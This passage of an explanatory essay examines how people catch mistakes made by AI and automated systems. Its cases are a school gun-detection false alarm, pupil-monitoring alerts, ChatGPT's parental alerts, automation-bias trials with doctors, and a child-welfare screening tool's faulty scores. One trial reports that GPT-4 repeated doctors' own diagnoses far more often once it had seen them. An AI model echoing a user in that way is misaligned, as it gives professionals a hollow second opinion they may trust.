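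The school chose the software, so it should know how much human review the supplier provides and tell parents. It should also give pupils a way to report mistakes. Christodoulou points out that when a teacher gets something wrong in front of a class, two or three pupils usually put up their hands. In a private chat, only one pupil sees the mistake, and nobody has told them what to do about it. A button that sent the message to the class teacher and the supplier would help pupils who notice a mistake. To catch the mistakes pupils miss, the supplier should have someone check a random sample of approved messages and contact the pupils who received any with errors.

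Schools can't judge ed tech products on their own. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a pilot funded by the UK government found most companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate". The government still plans to bring AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils and has chosen six suppliers to develop the tools (Computer Weekly, *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, 2026). A head teacher who buys one of those tools will reasonably assume that the government has checked it. If the government hasn't, ministers would share responsibility for errors that checking would have revealed.

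## Automated alerts about children at school and at home

An alert about a gun or a suicide threat can bring the police to a child within minutes, which leaves much less time to correct a mistake than the weeks a teacher may have when an AI tutor gets something wrong. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the police reached a student 19 minutes after an alert.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside the school while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert, a program that searches video for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of this timeline:

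| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Sent an alert about a possible gun |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police representative | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| After 7:17 | The resource officer | Called the local police precinct, because it was after school hours |
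| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | Arrived to look for a suspicious person with a weapon |

Omnilert's staff had looked at the image before 7:04 and passed it on. A company spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, and that most people would still think so. The police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

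The principal didn't know about the cancellation. She had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. According to The Banner, the principal told investigators that she had tried to contact the safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

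The four boys have since sued. Simpson (2026) summarises their complaint in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. The complaint alleges that eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn, made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no weapon. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, because running "would have been a real problem". Allen went into therapy and, a month later, was still avoiding the benches where he had been sitting.

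Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police, and a police representative had helped to cancel it. So someone in the department that sent the officers already knew there was no gun. A hospital following the handover rules described earlier would have required each recipient to confirm the update, but nobody had to do so here.

### What the supplier, the school and the county said

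Omnilert at first called the alert a "false positive" and said that the system had worked as designed. After the boys sued in November 2026, the company apologised and said that the incident should not have happened. But it still defended its process, arguing in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) that missing a real gun is the worst outcome, that the school's safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, and that everyone who had received it was notified.

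The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" and resisted calls for a comprehensive evaluation, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. A school system spokesperson initially said the principal had followed protocol, but later clarified that administrators are expected to contact the central safety office directly. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. A county councilman, Julian Jones, asked for a review, after which he, the schools and the police agreed on annual retraining.

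I think most of the blame belongs to the school system. The principal should have checked that the alert was still active before she involved the police. It had been cancelled 11 minutes earlier. But if the school system's own spokesperson was unsure of the protocol, the principal may have been too. The inspector general could not verify that principals had attended in-person training, because nobody produced attendance records. The school system also chose to send alerts to principals "for awareness", without making sure they understood that someone else would decide whether to call the police.

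Omnilert shares the blame if its messages made a cancellation easy to miss. Even if everyone was notified, as the company says, that doesn't excuse it if the principal was looking at an enlarged picture of what seemed to be a gun. The officers would have to explain why they handcuffed three boys the alert wasn't about. Allen couldn't have prevented any of this, since he didn't know the software had flagged him.

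The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, using the company's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, already sends its alerts only to its security team. The district's safety director told The Banner that principals "are not security experts."

The report also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software looks at objects and ignores a person's race. This is weak evidence, because a program that never records race could still make more mistakes with dark-skinned hands or in poorly lit schools. Finding out would require comparing false alarms across groups of pupils. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys, which no one can determine by inspecting the software.

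*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives the inspector general's figures for how often the system raises needless alarms. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. At those rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would need the police. Some of the rest were replica guns or other things worth checking, so these figures don't mean the software was mistaken 99 percent of the time.

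The software can also miss a real gun. A pupil injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but did not detect the gunman's pistol before he fired. No court has yet ruled on the claim. Making the software less sensitive would spare some pupils a search but could cause it to miss more guns. Baltimore County could have avoided the search without changing the sensitivity, by letting only its safety office call the police about an alert.

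### Software that reads what pupils write

Many US schools also monitor pupils' documents, emails and chats. Gaggle, a company that sells this service, uses AI to look for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers in school accounts. MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* describes two levels of alert. "Questionable content" covers bullying, violent stories and mentions of suicide with no sign of immediate danger, and an administrator should review it. A "possible student situation" is an imminent threat, and Gaggle contacts an administrator at once.

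Suppliers seldom publish their false-alarm rates, so most of what we know comes from records journalists have obtained. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, and over 200 came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). The principal's office summoned pupils from a photography class over suspected nudity in their pictures. The software had deleted the pictures from their school accounts, and the pupils could show the error only because some had kept copies.

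That leaves over 400 alerts that officials thought were about something real. The analysis doesn't show how serious these were, or how many children in danger the software missed.

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about a tenth of enrolment. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* describes one of them, a girl whom the principal's office called in over a mildly violent scene in a short story. She was glad the school was being careful but thought it went a bit far. A counsellor at another school in the district said that alerts let her meet pupils she might not otherwise have met. That is a benefit even when the alert is wrong, but a counsellor could also meet new pupils without software reading their stories.

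Alerts also arrive when nobody is at work. Lawrence introduced Gaggle in the week of Thanksgiving 2023, and by mid-December administrators had received nearly 190 alerts, many outside school hours. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that the superintendent admitted staff were unprepared. A principal who gets an alert at 2 a.m. may be asleep, but parents who know the school monitors messages may assume somebody is watching. The district could pay staff to read alerts overnight, or it could tell families that no one reads them until morning.

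### What adults do with an alert

Some alerts have had serious consequences for pupils. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans after her friends teased her about her tanned skin, and the school's software flagged it. Her mother says that within hours the authorities had arrested, interrogated and strip-searched her, and that she spent the night in jail (UNB's *Students face arrests and office calls over AI surveillance false alarms*).

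*Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes an Arizona boy who was at home drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke threatening to shoot up the school, read it aloud to his mother, and deleted it without ever sending or saving it. The principal phoned less than an hour later. The mother explained that it was a joke, and the boy had a spotless record, but the school suspended him. His family has sued.

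The software could not have detected that the boy was joking to his mother, but the principal could have found out, because he had a witness on the phone. An alert like this is a reasonable ground for calling a parent. Once the call had shown that there was no threat, however, the principal's mistake was much less excusable than the software's.

The hardest cases involve suicide. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office* (2025). Some of these children may be alive because they were hospitalised, while others may have spent a frightening night in a psychiatric unit over an offhand remark. The total doesn't show how many there are of each. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the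 Inquirer that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and don't feel it helped.

Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district over the monitoring in August 2025, citing privacy and press freedom. During the case, the district switched from Gaggle to a similar product without announcing it, and was slow to release records about the change. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees for breaking the state's open-records law (Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The order did not decide whether the monitoring is lawful, which a jury is due to consider in January 2027.

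### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

When the thing a detector looks for is rare, most alarms from even a good detector will be false, so these false alarms aren't necessarily the result of careless engineering.

Suppose a district has 10,000 pupils, and in a given week ten of them write something showing they are in a suicidal crisis. The software catches 90 percent of these pupils and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. These figures are invented, and they probably overstate how accurate such software is.

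| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged pupil is really in crisis is

9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8 percent.

About 11 out of 12 alerts are false, although the software is correct for 99 percent of pupils. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 99 percent figure, and a head teacher might easily think it means that 99 percent of alerts are true.

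The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of pupils who are in crisis. If 100 of the 10,000 were in crisis, the same software would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so nearly half its alerts would be right. This is one reason to use such software more readily for pupils whom a counsellor is already worried about than for a whole district. Lawrence's alerts seem to have been right more often than in the example, but officials there counted all kinds of problems, not only suicidal crises.

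A human reviewer can remove most false alarms. If someone at the supplier read all 109 messages and dismissed 90 false alarms and one real one, the school would receive 18 alerts, eight of them real. Staff would be much more likely to take each one seriously. But two of the ten children in crisis would go unnoticed instead of one, and the reviewer would probably never learn of the mistake.

### Is it better to check needlessly than to miss a suicide?

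Supporters of monitoring can accept these figures and still want the alerts. A needless conversation causes a pupil some embarrassment, which is much less harmful than missing a pupil who then dies by suicide. If the difference is that large, 100 false alarms may be acceptable for the sake of nine real ones.

To see how far this goes, suppose that one in 50 of the pupils in crisis would die without help, and that a prompt check halves the risk. Each real alert then prevents 0.01 deaths on average, so it takes 100 real alerts to save one life. About 1,100 false alarms come with them:

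100 × (100 ÷ 9) ≈ 1,100.

If each needless check is a ten-minute talk with a counsellor, the false alarms take about 185 hours for every life saved, which hardly anyone would call too much. If adults instead hospitalised one flagged pupil in seven, as in Polk County, they would hospitalise roughly 170 children for each life saved, though many of them would not need it. If they sent armed police to every check, someone might well be killed.

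The argument therefore supports a gentle check, but it weakens as the response becomes harsher. Omnilert's version has the same limit. The danger of missing a gun justifies sending a doubtful image to a trained reviewer, but it does not justify sending eight officers once the reviewers have found no gun.

Gentle checks also have drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. A school counsellor who received 109 alerts a week would soon develop alert fatigue and might skim the one that mattered. Pupils could learn to keep their feelings out of anything a school can read. That would protect them from needless visits to the office, but a child who would otherwise have written about suicide in a journal might tell nobody.

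A school can keep most of the benefit by deciding in advance who responds to each kind of alert. A counsellor who knows the pupil could handle most alerts about self-harm and check whether the worrying sentence comes from an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. The school would call the police only about a specific, credible and immediate threat, and would never suspend anyone because of an alert alone.

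### When ChatGPT alerts a parent

Children also confide in chatbots at home, where no school is responsible for reading what they write. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. The details below come from its announcements at the time.

A parent and a teenager must first link their accounts. If the software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, it sends the case to a small team of specially trained people. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. Parents don't get general access to the conversations. OpenAI said it would share only what a parent needs to know to keep the teenager safe.

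The human review should remove many false alarms, as in the example above, but it takes time. At launch, the company expected alerts to reach parents within hours. That may be soon enough for a teenager whose mood has been getting worse for weeks, but it is much too slow for one who has already taken pills. The chatbot itself must therefore urge that teenager to call an ambulance or wake someone in the house.

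OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes alert a parent when there was no real danger, and said it preferred that to staying silent. This seems right for most families, because a false alarm usually leads to a worried conversation at home. However, a teenager who has not linked an account does not get this protection. Teenagers can also unlink their accounts, though the parent is then notified.

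The parent who receives an alert may also be the danger. Suppose Leah, who is 15, tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her stepfather hits her. If the linked account is his, an alert could tell him that she has been talking about him, and even an alert without details would make him wonder what she had said. OpenAI said at launch that it was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if someone's life was in immediate danger and no parent could be reached. That example doesn't cover Leah, because her stepfather could be reached.

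Reviewers should therefore look for signs of abuse before they contact a parent. Leah has said who is hurting her, so a careful reviewer would know not to alert him, but many children in her position wouldn't say. It would help if teenagers could name a second adult when they link their accounts, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, whose name the parent couldn't see or remove. An abusive parent could still pressure a child to reveal the name. If Leah hadn't named a second adult, the reviewer should contact child protection services, or the police if the danger was immediate.

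### Who must report abuse?

If Leah told a teacher the same thing, the law would be clear. Every US state requires certain professionals to report suspected child abuse or neglect to child protection services or the police. These mandated reporters usually include teachers, doctors, nurses, counsellors and social workers. They don't need proof, and a reasonable suspicion is generally enough. In many states, a teacher who tells the head teacher must still make their own report. Some states, including Maryland, require every adult to report.

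The duty to report covers only abuse and neglect. A pupil who writes about suicide because of exam results may urgently need help, but a teacher who reads what the pupil wrote usually has no abuse to report. The teacher's duty to act then comes from ordinary obligations to look after pupils and from the school's rules.

These laws place duties on people and sometimes on institutions. An AI can't owe such a duty because it is not a legal person, and state reporting laws generally don't list the companies that run chatbots. In a state where everyone must report, an employee who read Leah's messages might have to report them. But it is unclear how the law applies to a reviewer who works in another state and knows only the child's account.

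Federal law imposes a narrower duty on online companies. Companies that know of apparent child sexual abuse images on their services must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and since 2024 they must also report apparent child sex trafficking and online enticement. This law doesn't require them to search for any of these, or to report a child's typed account of a beating.

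So a trained reviewer at a software company could read clear evidence that a child is being beaten and have no legal duty to tell anyone, while Leah's teacher, who would have to report it, never sees the message. I think the law should require a company to report when one of its human reviewers has read a credible account of serious abuse. The law should not require a report based on the AI's flag alone, because the base-rate problem means that child protection services would receive too many false alarms and send investigators to the homes of many innocent families.

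When a school buys monitoring software, its contract can, without any new law, require the supplier to send any alert about possible abuse to a named mandated reporter, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person would then have a legal duty to judge the evidence and to report it if it gave reasonable grounds for suspicion. The contract should also forbid the supplier from alerting a parent first.

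## Whether professionals notice when the AI is wrong

Nearly every arrangement described so far relies on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. Two studies differ widely on how well people do this. In Pakistan, doctors with 20 hours of AI training did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, staff often made sound decisions even when a computer fault showed them the wrong risk scores.

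### Doctors who got wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 Pakistani doctors that ran from June to August 2025. The doctors had all studied what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference works, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

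| | Sound advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference in the other three must be twice as large. For the first-choice diagnosis, that is

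2 × (90.5 − 76.1) ≈ 29 percentage points.

The doctors would then still have put the right diagnosis first in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors. Some may have done so without noticing any error, because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Because the trial had no group working without AI, it can't show how often wrong advice led doctors into mistakes they would have avoided on their own. It shows only that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice. The 84.9 percent includes any benefit from the good advice. A doctor who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice would lose that benefit and, even without automation bias, could score lower than the group given good advice.

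*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a breast-screening experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without an AI's prompts. The readers typically found 71 percent of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone, but only 39 percent when they used the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people look less carefully where the AI has marked nothing.

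Experience only partly helps professionals resist wrong suggestions. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The problem may not be specific to AI, since a third experiment found that wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

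The Pakistani trial doesn't show that training is useless. All 44 doctors had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

The researchers also chose how often the AI was wrong, so the study measures only how doctors react to its mistakes. Suppose the AI were wrong in 2 percent of cases instead of half, and each wrong answer lowered the chance of a correct diagnosis by 29 percentage points. The doctors would then misdiagnose about six more cases per 1,000 (0.02 × 0.29 ≈ 0.006). The real number could be higher, because doctors who seldom see the AI fail have less reason to check it.

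Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that doctors wrote with and without an AI's help. A computer could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the AI. This is mildly reassuring, but if the AI usually agreed with the doctors, copied notes would look much like the doctors' own, and a few wrong assessments among many sound ones would be hard to detect this way.

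### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation of some reports, including those of sexual abuse, but the staff have a choice about most others, such as those of neglect or truancy. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that estimates risk from public records about the family.

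*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, which estimated how likely each child was to be the subject of another report or to end up living away from home, and converted these estimates into scores from 1 to 20. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. If the score for living away from home was 18 or more, the screen also displayed a "mandatory" label, but staff could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

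Some time after the launch, the live system was found to have been miscalculating some of its inputs, sometimes returning zeros for facts that were in the family's records. The displayed score was usually, but not always, close to the correct one. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions up to December 2017.

| What staff saw | What the score should have been | Share investigated |
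|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All such cases, whether or not the label was right | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

Staff overrode 43 percent of the mistaken labels, modestly more than the 34 percent they overrode among all labels. More than half of the wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation. Some might have faced one even without the label, because staff investigated about 45 percent of all reports in the study.

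Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated families whose true score was higher about twice as often as the other families in that range. They usually had good reason, since more than half of these investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations. Even when the displayed score for living away from home was more than 12 points too low, staff investigated the highest-risk cases about as often as when the label appeared.

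For the children, a score that was wrongly low was the more important mistake to catch, because it could have left a child in danger without a visit. But a needless investigation can also frighten a family.

A worker who overrides a strange score may not suspect that the software is getting other families' scores wrong too. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out these rates, so the hospital or county has to do it by comparing many predictions with what happened.

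The county was responsible for the faulty scores in the same way, because it ran the system and could have compared the displayed scores with the underlying records. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for disclosing the fault, which organisations seldom do.

### What happened to the tool afterwards

The county used the first version until November 2018 and then changed the model, its data and the rules for its use, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Methodology V2* (2019). De-Arteaga and colleagues studied events from before those changes, so their results don't show how staff would respond to a fault in the current version.

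Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises an evaluation that the department later commissioned from Stanford researchers. After staff began using the tool, they investigated high-risk children more often and low-risk children less often. A smaller share of investigated children later had to leave home. The gap between Black and white children in the likelihood of being investigated narrowed by 32 percent, though this could be due to chance. A separate study using another method found a statistically significant narrowing of 46 percent.

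The Stanford evaluation compared 2015 and 2016 with a period from late 2019 to early 2021, which included the start of the pandemic. The county had also changed other policies in between, so the tool may not have caused all of the improvement. The evaluation also didn't test whether staff can recognise a wrong score.

The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as supporting call screeners. By 2024, Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado were using similar tools, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024).

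### Why the hotline staff did better

We can't say whether the hotline staff or the doctors in Pakistan were more alert to errors, because the two measures aren't comparable. Hotline staff overrode fewer than half of the mistaken labels, while the doctors may have reached the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases with planted errors. Still, the wrong scores had surprisingly little effect on the hotline's decisions.

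The most likely reason is that staff had independent information. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still correctly showed the facts that the fault had turned into zeros. A long history of earlier reports would have given a worker good reason to doubt a low score. The Pakistani doctors had only the same written case as the AI. They could look up a disease, but to find an error in the AI's reasoning they had to work through the case themselves. Sánchez suggests that this is a general difficulty with AI diagnosis, because checking a conclusion takes about as much effort as reaching it. A doctor can check a marked spot on a scan much faster.

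Discretion explains less of the difference, since the doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, while hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a label. But hotline staff still needed some discretion, because if the labels had been truly mandatory, the county would have investigated every wrongly labelled family. County officials defend the tool by pointing out that workers can override it, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. This is a good defence only if workers also have the information and time to do so.

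De-Arteaga and colleagues think having time to inspect the records helped, and they cite research linking time pressure to overreliance. But time helps only if professionals have something to check the AI against. The Pakistani doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and still made mistakes.

The form of the advice may also affect whether professionals notice errors. Hotline staff saw a number with no explanation. An explanation might have revealed the zeros, but it might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records. ChatGPT explains its answers in fluent prose, which can make a wrong answer seem well considered.

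Blame for a missed error should depend on what the worker could have seen, as with the doctors who reviewed AMIE's notes. If an employer gave its staff the AI's summary but no access to the record, most of the blame would belong to the employer.

The hotline staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, an advantage that later hires may not have. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who use the score from their first day would do as well, and nobody appears to have tested this.

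### Do people lose the skill of working alone?

The best evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video and marks suspicious spots. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without the AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

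Two larger studies found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of the AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a Japanese hospital that installed the AI in half of its examination rooms.

| Country | Doctors | When they worked without the AI | What they found without it |
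|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19, all experienced | Before it arrived, then while using it for other patients | Adenomas in 28.4%, then 22.4% of examinations |
| Norway | 6 experienced | Before using it, then after giving it up | Polyps of 5 mm or more in 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Norway | 7 less experienced | Before using it, then after giving it up | Polyps of 5 mm or more in 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| Japan | 53 | Over three years, while using it for other patients | No decline in adenoma detection |

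Sánchez points out that the Polish result may have come from a change in patients between the two periods, or from the season. Pedersen and colleagues suggest instead that the loss is real but temporary. The Polish doctors were using the AI on other patients at the time, so they may have grown used to waiting for its marks, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it.

The Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing, because its doctors also switched between working with and without the AI and did not get worse. But the study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary improvement to hide a small loss of skill, and the researchers didn't assign patients at random.

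The Norwegian study cannot rule out a small lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent interval runs from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 percent. The Norwegian results make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, though the Norwegian study counted polyps and the Polish study counted adenomas.

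The Japanese researchers concluded in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of lost skill differ too much to settle the question. Budzyń and colleagues say their study suggests hypotheses but does not prove them. A hospital that uses such software should still measure how well its doctors work without it, because the software will sometimes fail or be unavailable.

Losing some skill isn't always harmful. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise one task less because they are giving more attention to others, such as examining parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They think this becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills its doctors need if the AI is unavailable or misleading.

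### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious way to keep professionals thinking is to have them write down their own judgment before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this with 70 US doctors. They set up GPT-4 as a teammate that diagnosed each written case, listed where its answer agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised each suggested diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it.

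Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's view averaged 75 percent at first and 82 percent after seeing it. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85 percent, and the AI alone averaged 87. The three-point difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance. But the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

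Deciding first is meant to protect patients in the few cases where the AI is wrong, and this trial wasn't designed to measure that, because the researchers planted no errors. When the AI is usually better than the doctor, any design that makes doctors rely on it will tend to raise the average score, so the result is only weak evidence against deciding first. The trial does show that a second opinion can do harm. After seeing the AI's view, the doctors who had answered first made their final diagnosis or next steps worse in 12 of 146 cases, though they improved them in 52. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

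The AI's diagnoses also depended on whether it or the doctor went first. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, but only 3 percent of the time when it went first. An AI that mostly repeats the doctor's ideas adds little as a second opinion, so the software should finish its own diagnosis before it receives the doctor's.

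Deciding before seeing the AI's advice took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds excluding doctors who didn't follow the instructions. For a doctor who sees 30 patients a day, that would add between 29 and 46 minutes. Real appointments could differ, because the doctors in the trial didn't question or examine anyone. Penda's clinicians in Kenya already write their plans before the AI checks them, but they ignored many sound warnings. Nobody there has compared this approach with showing the AI's advice first. A record of the doctor's first opinion might also influence jurors if the patient later sued.

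### Warning lights

Software can also show the professional how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. As in the earlier Pakistani trial, the doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

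The doctors who got the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. These doctors got the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If someone inserts a mistake into a good answer, three independent models probably won't make the same mistake. A mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own may come from a misleading case or a gap in the medical literature, and the other models could make it too. If they did, the light would be green, and the doctor would have another reason to accept the wrong answer.

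Even a good light would run into the base-rate problem in a clinic, where much less of the advice would be wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of sound ones. These invented figures give the following results for 1,000 answers:

| | Half the answers are wrong | 5% of the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong answers | 400 | 40 |
| Red lights on sound answers | 50 | 95 |
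| Share of red lights that are right | 89% | 30% |

A doctor in the trial would soon have learned to take a red light seriously, but in a clinic seven out of ten red lights would be unnecessary, and doctors could develop alert fatigue.

Checking an answer after a red light takes much longer than reading the light. If each check took three minutes, the 135 red lights in the last column would take nearly seven hours per 1,000 answers, or ten minutes for each wrong answer found. This would be worthwhile for a dangerous drug but perhaps not for a skin cream. Nobody appears to have tested these warnings with real patients, or for long enough to find out whether doctors stop looking at them.

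### Planted errors and practice without the AI

An employer could insert occasional test errors into the AI's work to see whether its staff catch them. This would measure their attention directly, and staff who knew tests were coming might read more carefully. If a professional approved a test error, the software would have to stop it from reaching the patient or pupil, and then tell the professional what they had missed.

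Testing doctors with planted errors takes little time. If a doctor reviews 50 AI drafts a day and one of them is a test, the work increases by about 2 percent. After 50 working days, the doctor has seen 50 planted errors. If the doctor caught 40, their true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who approves drafts without reading them, but not to rank careful colleagues.

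The main weakness of testing staff with planted errors is that they might learn to recognise those errors and still miss real ones. An employer could reduce this risk by planting mistakes the AI has made before. There seems to be no published trial of planted errors in live clinical or teaching work, so it is unclear whether the tests would make staff more careful or just more suspicious of their employer.

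Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Doctors can practise during ordinary work or in simulations. Practising during ordinary work takes little extra time, but patients may lose the AI's help. In one trial of 685 colonoscopy patients that Sánchez cites, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent with the AI and 40.4 percent without it. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant benefit for experienced doctors, so their patients might lose little. Less experienced doctors could practise on recorded examinations, which would take time out of their working day but put no patient at a disadvantage. Nobody has yet shown that either kind of practice prevents a loss of skill.

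### Limits on how many cases one person checks

All these designs require the professional to have time to think. A tutor who must approve a message every 11 seconds can't write down an answer first or investigate a red light. An employer could therefore limit how many cases each person reviews in an hour.

Of these designs, a limit on caseload requires the most predictable amount of extra staff time. In the earlier example, the doctor needs two hours to approve 240 draft replies at 30 seconds each. At two minutes each, the clinic would need eight hours of doctors' time, four times as much. If writing a reply from scratch takes three minutes, the AI would then save one minute per reply instead of two and a half.

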